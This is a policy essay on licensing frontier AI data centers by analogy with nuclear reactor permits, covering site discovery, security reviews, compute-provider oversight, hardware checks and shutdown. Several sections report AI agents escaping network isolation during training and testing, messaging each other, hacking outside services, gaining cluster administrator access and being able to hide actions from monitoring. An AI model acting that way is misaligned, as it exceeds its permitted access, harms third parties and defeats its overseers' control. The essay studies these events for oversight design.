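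Only part of a large data center is fixed in place and slow to build. The building and its power supply stay where they are, but about two-thirds of the money goes into equipment that trucks can carry to another building. A data center owner that loses its permit can sell its chips or install them elsewhere, while a reactor owner is left with a half-built reactor.

### How outsiders find a data center

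Epoch AI usually hears of a site through a company announcement, a news story, a database or a social media post, and then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above, so the researchers look for three features together. AI hardware gives off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside, usually as rows of units with large fans. Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in a line beside the building. A substation stands nearby, since even a site with its own power plant almost always connects to the grid eventually.

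The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size. The researchers measure the units and fans, work out how much heat each unit can remove, and then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also produce. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. To convert power to computing capacity, they infer which chips the owner was buying at the time and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs.

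These estimates can be badly wrong. The researchers once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site that appears to have 20 megawatts could easily have 15 or 27. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which owners to question, but they would not prove in court that a site near the threshold needs a license.

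Documents are more useful than images for approval before construction, because a satellite has nothing to photograph until someone clears the land. Companies generally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and the building plans. Tax agreements sometimes give similar details, and grid operators and utilities disclose some large requests for power. The Memphis utility, for example, mentioned power requests for Colossus 2. These records have gaps, since local governments differ in what they publish and companies change their plans. A licensing authority could fill some gaps by requiring utilities to report every request above a certain size.

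In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. By the end of the month, the database listed 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The rest of the world's capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, concentrates on the largest sites, and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States.

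Some sites are hard to find, however. Small data centers get less news coverage, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling fans, even though one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI normally includes a site if it will have roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. A cluster that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days needs less than half that much power, so a regulator could not rely on this kind of tracking to find every site that matters.

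Even a perfect estimate of a site's size doesn't show who is using it, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret. The users can also change while the site is under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene as an example of how plans change. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of that expansion. Anthropic began using Colossus 2 in June 2026, more than a year after work there started. A regulator approving the site when work started could have examined SpaceXAI, but not a customer that came later.

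### The permit for TerraPower's Natrium reactor

In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade. The plant, near Kemmerer, Wyoming, uses TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium design. It will normally supply 345 megawatts of electricity, less than a third of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 could use.

TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, estimated in 2021 that Kemmerer 1 would cost roughly $4 billion, according to Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026). Reuters' *US cost sharing thrusts next gen nuclear into construction phase* (2026) gave the same estimate, with the federal government paying half. Colossus 2 has cost about twelve times as much, if Epoch AI's figures are right.

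The reactor will take far longer to build, though. TerraPower chose the site in November 2021 and applied for a construction permit in March 2024. NRC staff finished their technical review in less than 18 months, well ahead of schedule (NRC 2026), and the company had its permit two years after applying. It expects to complete construction by 28 February 2031, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). SpaceXAI went from cleared land to more than a million H100-equivalents in less than 16 months, which is less time than the NRC spent considering TerraPower's application.

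To issue the permit, the NRC had to find that the company was technically and financially qualified and could build and run the plant at that location without undue risk to the public. The NRC's notice, *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026), also includes a finding that the permit would not harm the country's defense and security. US SFR Owner is the TerraPower subsidiary that holds the permit. Without these findings, the NRC could have refused the permit before anyone built the reactor.

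The permit does not allow the company to operate the plant, and the commissioners noted that they had not approved the design. They accepted that some safety questions would remain open during construction, including whether the hot sodium could react with the molten salt that stores the plant's heat. NRC staff proposed a condition requiring the company to report every year on its research into the equipment where the sodium and salt come closest. TerraPower (2026) plans to apply for an operating license by March 2028, and the NRC will then decide whether the finished plant is safe to run.

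A data center regulator could also decide in two stages, first whether the center may be built, then whether training may begin. But the second decision would settle less than it does for a reactor. By the time a reactor is complete, engineers can answer the open questions about its design, and the plant will do the same thing for decades. A data center's operator can change what the machines compute at any time after approval.

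TerraPower also broke ground on the non-nuclear part of the plant in June 2024, 21 months before it had the permit. In May 2025, an NRC exemption allowed it to build the buildings for heat storage and electricity generation. Levesque explained in Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) that separating these buildings from the reactor had put about two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's authority instead of the NRC's. TerraPower had ordered all the equipment with long delivery times by February 2025.

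Early work saves time, but it makes a refusal more expensive and probably less likely. The same would be true of data centers if the law let companies put up the building and power supply first and made them wait for approval only to install the chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a company would have spent about $12 billion per gigawatt before the regulator decided. That would put a lot of pressure on the regulator to approve, although the company could still use the building for ordinary cloud computing if it were refused.

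### What a siting review would examine

Much of the NRC's siting review would not apply to a data center, because keeping a training cluster away from towns does not protect anyone from a copied model. Distance is becoming less important for some reactors too. The Natrium plant's emergency planning zone extends only a quarter of a mile, partly because its coolant is at low pressure. Reviewers of a data center would have more reason to examine physical security, network connections and the means of cutting power.

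Reviewers would have to assume that an attacker knows where the site is, since the cooling equipment reveals its location. They would also have to consider the risk that someone working on construction could hide a device in a wall or a piece of equipment, long before the first model arrives. Stargate Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, from many different companies, and Epoch AI points out how hard it is to vet everyone on such a large project. This risk is one of the better arguments for approving security plans before construction, because guards and cameras added later would not find a device that was already hidden.

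The speed of a site's outside connection determines how quickly a thief could copy a model out. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, enough for a trillion numbers at 16-bit precision. Copying them would take under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A regulator could approve a slow connection, which developers would find inconvenient, for a site that only trains models, but not for one that also serves millions of customers. The plans should also show any fast private links to other data centers, since the operator might use them to train one model across several sites.

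Switching off the grid connection may not be enough to shut down the site. Stargate Abilene was designed to run on its own gas-fired power at first and connect to the grid later. The plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Colossus 2 has batteries, and its gas turbines are across the state line in Mississippi, so a shutdown order from a Tennessee authority might not apply to them. The reviewers would need a plan showing every power source and a way to disconnect all of them. Texas already requires something similar for its grid. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires new users with at least 75 megawatts of demand to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

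Cutting the power would stop the computation but leave the weights on the storage drives. The review would therefore have to cover where the operator keeps the weights and who could remove them during a shutdown.

Almost none of this depends on where the data center is built. A reactor's site determines which earthquakes and floods it must withstand, but a secure server hall needs much the same protection in Ohio as in Texas. A company that builds many similar data centers could get one standard design approved, as a reactor vendor can under Part 52, and each local review could then be short. Short reviews would help the regulator keep up with companies that build a data center in a year or two.

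Companies can also choose among many locations. A signal from Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York, while a model might need ten seconds to write a long answer, so users would hardly notice if the data center were farther away. A regulator could therefore refuse one site without making the company's service worse. But the company could also move its project to another state, so a license would have to be national. A single project could move abroad, but moving the whole industry would be harder because of the power it needs. AI data centers in the US may need 30 gigawatts by late 2027, which Epoch AI compares to about 90 percent of Britain's power generation.

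### Clusters that are already running

A licensing law would first have to deal with the data centers that companies have already built. For these, it is too late to require approval before the owners pour the first concrete or install the chips. Refusing a license would mean closing a facility worth tens of billions of dollars, and its customers might include hospitals or government offices that have nothing to do with frontier training.

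The law could give existing sites provisional permission to operate while their owners apply for a license. Owners could still make some improvements at that stage, such as adding better access controls or a way to disconnect the generators, but nobody can go back and vet the thousands of workers who built the sites.

The regulator could also review existing sites when they expand. SpaceXAI doubled the capacity of Colossus 2 in early 2026 and roughly doubled it again by June, and each step needed new cooling equipment and chips. The law could require the regulator to record every site's capacity on the day it took effect and to approve any increase, similar to the upgrade rule in Senator Sanders's moratorium bill. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, the site that was largest when the law took effect would, if it did not expand, have an eighth of the capacity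 of the largest site 21 months later.

The recorded figure would have to be computing capacity instead of megawatts to catch chip upgrades. If the law gave a year's notice, a company that can bring a cluster online in eight months could also build a new one before the law took effect, then claim the easier treatment for existing sites.

### Approvals that data centers already need

American data centers already need permits, but most of these concern pollution, water, building safety or land use, and the officials who grant them have no reason to ask what the chips will compute. Such permits can stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and some people in Michigan oppose the Stargate site there. Permits can also limit how a site gets its power, since federal air pollution rules effectively restrict large banks of diesel generators to short emergencies.

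Companies have found ways to get through this system faster. Epoch AI suggests that SpaceXAI may have put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi to get quicker approval, and that it may have installed some turbines elsewhere before it had permits. A licensing authority should expect the same behavior if it divides responsibility for a site among several offices.

Grid connection is another point of control. Texas, which has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state, paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause like this can delay a training cluster as effectively as a refused license, but it concerns electricity supply and does less to stop a company that brings its own gas turbines.

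The federal government briefly attached AI security conditions to leases of federal land. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. The companies would have to pay for construction, bring new clean power, meet security standards, and assess what the models they developed there meant for national security. These conditions were close to those of a facility license, but companies could avoid them by building on private land.

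President Trump's July 2025 order on faster permitting revoked the earlier order, ending the only recent federal conditions on AI security at domestic sites before they had much effect. The new order still offers federal land to data centers and directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and consider financial support, but none of this depends on how a company secures or tests its models.

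The closest existing equivalent to a facility license applies to data centers abroad. In 2024 the Department of Commerce extended its validated end-user program to them, which lets American companies ship controlled chips to an approved data center without a separate export license for each shipment. To get approval, the operator must describe the facility's physical and computer security, disclose its customers, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The program is a trade measure meant to keep chips and computing power away from hostile governments and their armed forces.

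This gives the United States some control over a data center in another country before the chips arrive. That control is weaker once the chips are in place, because American officials can withdraw the approval and stop further deliveries but have no direct power to order a foreign data center to close.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025, would have gone much further. It required licenses for exports of advanced chips to most of the world, capped how many each country could receive, and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. It also split the validated end-user program in two. Some companies from the United States and its closest allies could get a single approval for data centers in many countries, while others would need one for each country. The single approval was closer to an operator license than to a facility license.

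In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials drafted an export rule in 2026 that again included possible site inspections, but the draft is not binding. Export rules also don't cover data centers inside the United States, where the five largest are.

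## Operating conditions, inspection and shutdown at a licensed data center

Once the chips are running, a facility license works through conditions on the operator, inspections and the power to order a shutdown. How well these work depends on the last three site properties: the hazard is at the facility, inspectors can tell what the operator does there, and closing the facility ends the activity. A series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provides evidence on all three.

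### Where the hazard is

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, writing code and using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than on its public products. It had not given the agents internet access and meant them to work separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services.

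Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that takes effect at release, such as Senator Warner's 21-day deadline, would apparently not have covered it. The behavior also began before the July tests. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. A model can already act on other computers during this kind of training, so some of the danger exists at the developer's facilities before training ends.

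That is a reason to license the place where training happens, but the damage occurred elsewhere. The agents acted over a network, so putting OpenAI's computers in a remote location would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

Deciding which site a license should cover is also harder. OpenAI's models act inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which need not be in the same building as the training cluster. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet while outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, were testing them. A license for the training site would not have covered the evaluators' computers.

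Most of what the public knows about the July incident comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack but not the training runs in May, which are the best evidence that the hazard begins during training.

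### Six operating conditions

No government issues this kind of license, but the proposals and OpenAI's experience suggest six conditions. In the order in which an operator would need them, they are:

1. Security of weights: the operator controls who can read or copy a model's weights and keeps a list of every copy on the site.
2. Customer checks: before renting out a large cluster, the operator verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do.
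3. Notice of large runs: before a run begins, the developer tells the regulator how many chips it will use and for how long, and whether the model will be able to run code or use the internet.
4. Usage records: the operator logs chip use, power and network traffic, and keeps the logs for inspectors.
5. Network isolation: if a model can run code or use tools during a run, it has no route to the internet unless the regulator has agreed to one.
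6. A tested way to stop a run: the operator shows in regular drills that it can halt a run within a set time, and it needs the regulator's consent to restart a run that the regulator has stopped.

The first three resemble duties that Microsoft proposed for operators in 2023. The list of copies and the consent to restart have parallels in the British nuclear license.

Requiring network isolation in a license is easier than achieving it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July incident, the company added controls to its research systems so that no single failure would give a model a route to the internet. In September a configuration error still let a research model gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI then had teams of agents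 try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

An inspector who had read only the August plan might have concluded that the site met the condition. A better rule would require the operator to test its isolation with models at least as capable as the ones it is training, and to give the regulator the results. The regulator would also need outside testers. In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its public products, but the reviewers had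 not verified the fixes.

### Four roles for the company that owns the chips

Compute providers, the companies that own AI chips and make them available to developers, would do much of the work under these conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to airlines, which governments require to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. The paper proposes four similar roles for compute providers.

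As securers, providers protect the building, the hardware and the network. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues think their protection is probably enough against opportunistic thieves if the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly not enough against government hackers. A license could therefore require more than the industry's usual standard, but the developer would have to meet the higher standard too, because a provider cannot protect weights that a developer's employee leaves on a poorly secured laptop.

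Providers keep records of their customers and how they use the hardware. They already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. After an incident, officials could use the records to find out who ran what and where. They could also request totals that show how the industry is changing.

To verify what a customer has declared, the provider compares it with what the hardware is doing and asks for an explanation if they don't match. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate how much computation it used. They don't think a provider can confirm which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the developer's confidential code or data.

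Providers enforce rules by cutting off or slowing down a customer's access, which is easy for them because they already suspend accounts. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a government may have its own reasons to order a suspension, and a provider that finds a violation may only need to report it.

Heim and colleagues assign these roles to companies. They say they are more interested in the legal entity that owns the data centers than in the individual buildings, so their scheme is closer to an operator license than to a facility license. The two approaches could be combined by making the four roles a condition of each site's facility license.

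The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or depend on each other. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, but then the company would be checking itself. A regulator would need to assign its own inspectors, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, wherever a developer trains models in its own data center.

### Customer checks based on computation

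*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the customer checks in more detail. It models them on banking, where institutions must identify their customers, look more closely at risky ones and report suspicious activity.

Their scheme applies to customers who use more than a threshold number of operations. They suggest starting with a threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The provider adds up the chip-hours it bills to each customer and converts them into operations. It gets a warning when a customer reaches, for example, 50 percent and then 80 percent of the threshold, which leaves time for the checks. The provider ends the access of any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks.

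The customer gives the provider proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It also names everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it, and describes in general terms what it will use the computing for. The provider checks this information against government registers and sanctions lists, keeps records, and reports customers who match a high-risk profile that the government has defined. The government can order the provider to suspend anyone who breaks the rules.

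Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less and frontier developers use far more. An order for thousands of chips also usually involves negotiating with a sales team, so the provider learns about it early. This should make the scheme much cheaper than the banking rules it is modeled on. American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with those financial crime rules in 2022.

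Banking also shows that companies may ignore checks that nobody enforces. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A licensing authority could suspend a data center's license, which is a stronger threat than a fine, but it would have to be willing to do so.

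Customer checks would not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI would have passed them because it was well known and had an ordinary reason for using the chips. The checks are meant to keep dangerous customers away from large clusters, so the other conditions have to deal with dangerous behavior by a reputable customer's model.

### What the records can show

The most useful records are chip-hours, because providers already need them for billing and customers can hardly alter them. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. That is 28.8 million chip-hours, and the most computation the customer could have done is:

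maximum FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × FLOP/s per chip

At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the maximum is about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Training runs normally fall short of the chips' full rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the figure used in earlier examples, the customer performed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the training threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the customer would be just over it by the first calculation and well under it by the second.

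The published estimates also differ. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their rated speed, but if that rated speed is 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A license would therefore have to specify the calculation. Assuming that chips run at their full rated speed would be safer for early warnings, because it never underestimates a customer's computation. The regulator could then ask for measurements from the chips before deciding whether a run had crossed the threshold.

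Electricity use provides a separate check on the billing records. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 20,000 chips would draw about 28 megawatts, or roughly 40,000 megawatt-hours over the 60 days. If the operator claimed that the chips had been idle for half that time, the electricity meter should show whether that was true, because working chips use much more power than idle ones. The check is approximate because power use does not rise in exact proportion to computation.

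Network traffic helps show what kind of work a cluster is doing. Traffic inside the cluster shows which machines are working together, and a large training run tends to keep them busy at a steady rate. Providers also measure how much data leaves the site, so they might notice if someone copied a model's two terabytes of weights out of a cluster that normally sends very little. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can involve much less data.

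Software can combine these signals to classify a customer's work. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, it distinguished AI workloads based on ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that researchers mostly created the test workloads themselves, so results in real data centers could be worse. They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. For the few customers with very large clusters, though, an inspector could follow up every doubtful result in person.

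Heim and colleagues consider inference and pre-training the easiest workloads to recognize. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because it mixes training and inference, and it may involve a lot of traffic to and from sandboxes. OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened during reinforcement learning and testing.

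Even a correct classification shows only the size of a run, not what the model can do. The 28.8 million chip-hours could have gone into one large model or ten smaller ones. Egan and Heim point out that development as a whole can take two to four times as much computation as the training run, because developers try out and refine their designs. Two runs of the same size can also produce models with different abilities if the developers use different data or methods.

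OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents based on the research model drove most of the intrusion, while those based on Sol played a smaller part. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may not have tested both models in the same way or for the same amount of time. Still, an inspector with only chip-hour records would have had no reason to expect a difference, and would have had to test the models to learn what they could do.

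### What the operator itself missed

OpenAI had far more information than any landlord or visiting inspector, and it still missed what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed its tests. Its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

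Part of the problem was that OpenAI did not monitor all of its internal work. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. A license could therefore require an operator to monitor a model during training and testing at least as closely as after release.

OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that does much of this. Software checks the model's internal activity as the model generates each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computation it monitors. That is a large expense for a company to take on voluntarily if its competitors don't, but a license could require all of them to take it on.

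Monitoring a model's reasoning requires access to the model, which a company that only rents out the chips does not have. The inspector's job would be to check that the developer's system covers every run it should, that planted test cases trigger alerts, and that staff respond to them. Nuclear inspectors also rely heavily on an operator's own instruments, but they know what a correct reading looks like, and nobody has a comparable standard for an AI model's reasoning.

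### Which hardware checks are ready

Some proposals would have the chips themselves record or limit what they do, so that the regulator would not have to rely on the operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the published research on 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI hardware, and rated how close each is to practical use. These are the ones that matter most for a licensed site:

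| Readiness | Checking what happens | Restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Billing and usage records; classifying work when customers cooperate; rough power monitoring; on-site inspection | Suspending a customer's access |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; a register of chips; software that estimates a chip's location | Limits on cluster size through external network equipment |
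| Needs research and development | Secure counters on chips that total their operations; technical proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches in chips; disabling chips remotely |
| Speculative | | Chips that start a large run only with several parties' approval; limits on data exchange built into chips |

"Deployable now" means production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" means the check still needs engineering work but no basic research. Ansari based the ratings on other people's publications rather than hardware tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The ratings also give little information about accuracy. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other heavy computing as AI training.

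Counting operations on the chip would be especially useful, because it would replace the assumed 40 percent with a measurement. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the operator. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. A license that depended on them could not work fully until the early 2030s.

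Some chips also have a protected area where a customer can run a program and prove to an outsider what the program did, without revealing the code or data. A developer could use this to show that it ran a required safety test. In the products Ansari reviewed, however, the protection did not cover work shared among several AI chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands of them.

Most of the checks that are ready to use need the provider's cooperation or access to the building, and a facility license can require both. Inspectors could count the installed chips, compare them with the approved plans, trace the network cables and ask for a demonstration of the power cutoff. Ansari's main reservation about inspection is that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. An inspector who visits every month would see changes to the equipment but could miss a training run that started and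 finished between visits, unless the usage records were reliable. Checks built into the chips would matter more for an agreement between countries, because inspectors may not be able to enter the buildings.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop frontier training and start it again. Immediately after the July incident, the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed each type of work and let some resume under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pause did not stop all research.

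The second pause followed the September incident, covered OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after fixing flaws and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

Because a company can stop one kind of work and leave the rest running, a regulator could order a training run to stop without cutting off a hospital that rents chips in the same building. Such an order is easier to justify than one that closes the whole site. The pauses are weaker evidence about compulsory shutdown, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when it was safe to resume. It has promised to slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough, but no outside authority had to agree that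 it could not do so, or that it later could.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Stopping a run within an hour may be fast enough at a site with a slow connection to the outside, but not at one where a whole model could be transferred out in minutes.

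The shutdown must also work if the agents have interfered with the computers that control it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An operator that can stop a run only through software on the same cluster may be unable to stop it once agents have that access. The license should require a separate way to disconnect the network and the power, and the drills should include it.

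A stopped training run is easier to resume than a stopped reactor, because developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished weights. A company that lost its license could take the latest copy to another large cluster and continue. If all the large clusters in a country need licenses, the regulator can tell their operators to refuse the run, and the developer would have to go abroad or try to use smaller sites.

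### What remains after the site closes

After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had caused most of the trouble. A license could let the regulator order this whenever it stops a run. Quarantine works if the company knows where all the copies are. If someone has stolen a copy, or the developer has published the weights, closing the training site doesn't affect the copies held elsewhere. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or update a model once its developer has released the weights publicly.

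Running a copy of a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could barely hold a two-terabyte model, while 32 would leave some room for the computation and use about 45 kilowatts. A cluster able to train the model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about a thousand times as many chips and a thousand times as much power. Neither a facility license with a 20-megawatt threshold nor ControlAI's threshold of about 100 chips would cover the smaller installation.

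Anyone who has a copy of the model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations, that is at most 10^24, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about a month. Someone could therefore give the model a new skill or remove its safeguards at a much smaller site than the one that produced it.

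Other licensed operators could do little to stop someone from using a stolen model. They could refuse to rent chips to a known thief, but Heim and colleagues think providers currently have no way to block a particular model without looking at their customers' code or data. A licensed data center could therefore be running a stolen model without its operator knowing.

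## Resetting the thresholds as algorithms become more efficient

Better training methods keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability, so a later developer may be able to match a model that once required a licensed facility by training in a data center too small to need a license. This weakens the first of the six site properties, that the activity needs a special facility. How long a size threshold remains useful depends on how fast the required computation falls, and researchers disagree widely about that rate.

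### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a developer needed 10^25 operations last year and needs 10^24 for an equally good model today, efficiency has risen tenfold. Some of the gain comes from better algorithms and some from better training data, which is why Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

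Researchers have two main ways to estimate how quickly algorithms become more efficient. In the first, they pick a level of capability, usually a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. In the second, they fit an equation relating computation, capability and release date across many models. Both methods are short of data, because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used and models soon score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them.

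An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the score researchers choose as the target. Better algorithms seem to matter little if the score is easy, because old methods could also have reached it with somewhat more computation. If the score is hard, they seem to explain nearly everything, because old methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount. This problem is worst for the hardest capabilities, which regulators care about most.

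### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate for language models, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In the Epoch AI essay, one of the paper's authors now calls that assumption clearly false.

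Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models, then used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods, within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

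The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. The second Llama generation alone would give a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 would give 20, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. They also left out models trained with the help of a larger model.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development. Its researcher fitted a line for each of a dozen capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025, and got a median efficiency gain of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60. One level gave a factor of 2 and another nearly 30,000. A critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks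 in mind. The researcher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Some experiments suggest slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12 and better model designs 3.7. Their largest runs used just 10^19 operations, and they acknowledge that some improvements may help only in larger models. They also left out reinforcement learning, a major source of recent gains.

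Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because the followers know that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leading model's output. The catch-up rate is also closer to what a licensing authority needs to know, which is how soon someone could reproduce an existing capability at an unlicensed site. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, including all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

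### How long a size threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first needs R times as much computation as the smallest licensed cluster can perform in a run of the same length. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is R / g^t times the licensed minimum. It reaches the minimum when g^t = R, so:

t = ln R / ln g

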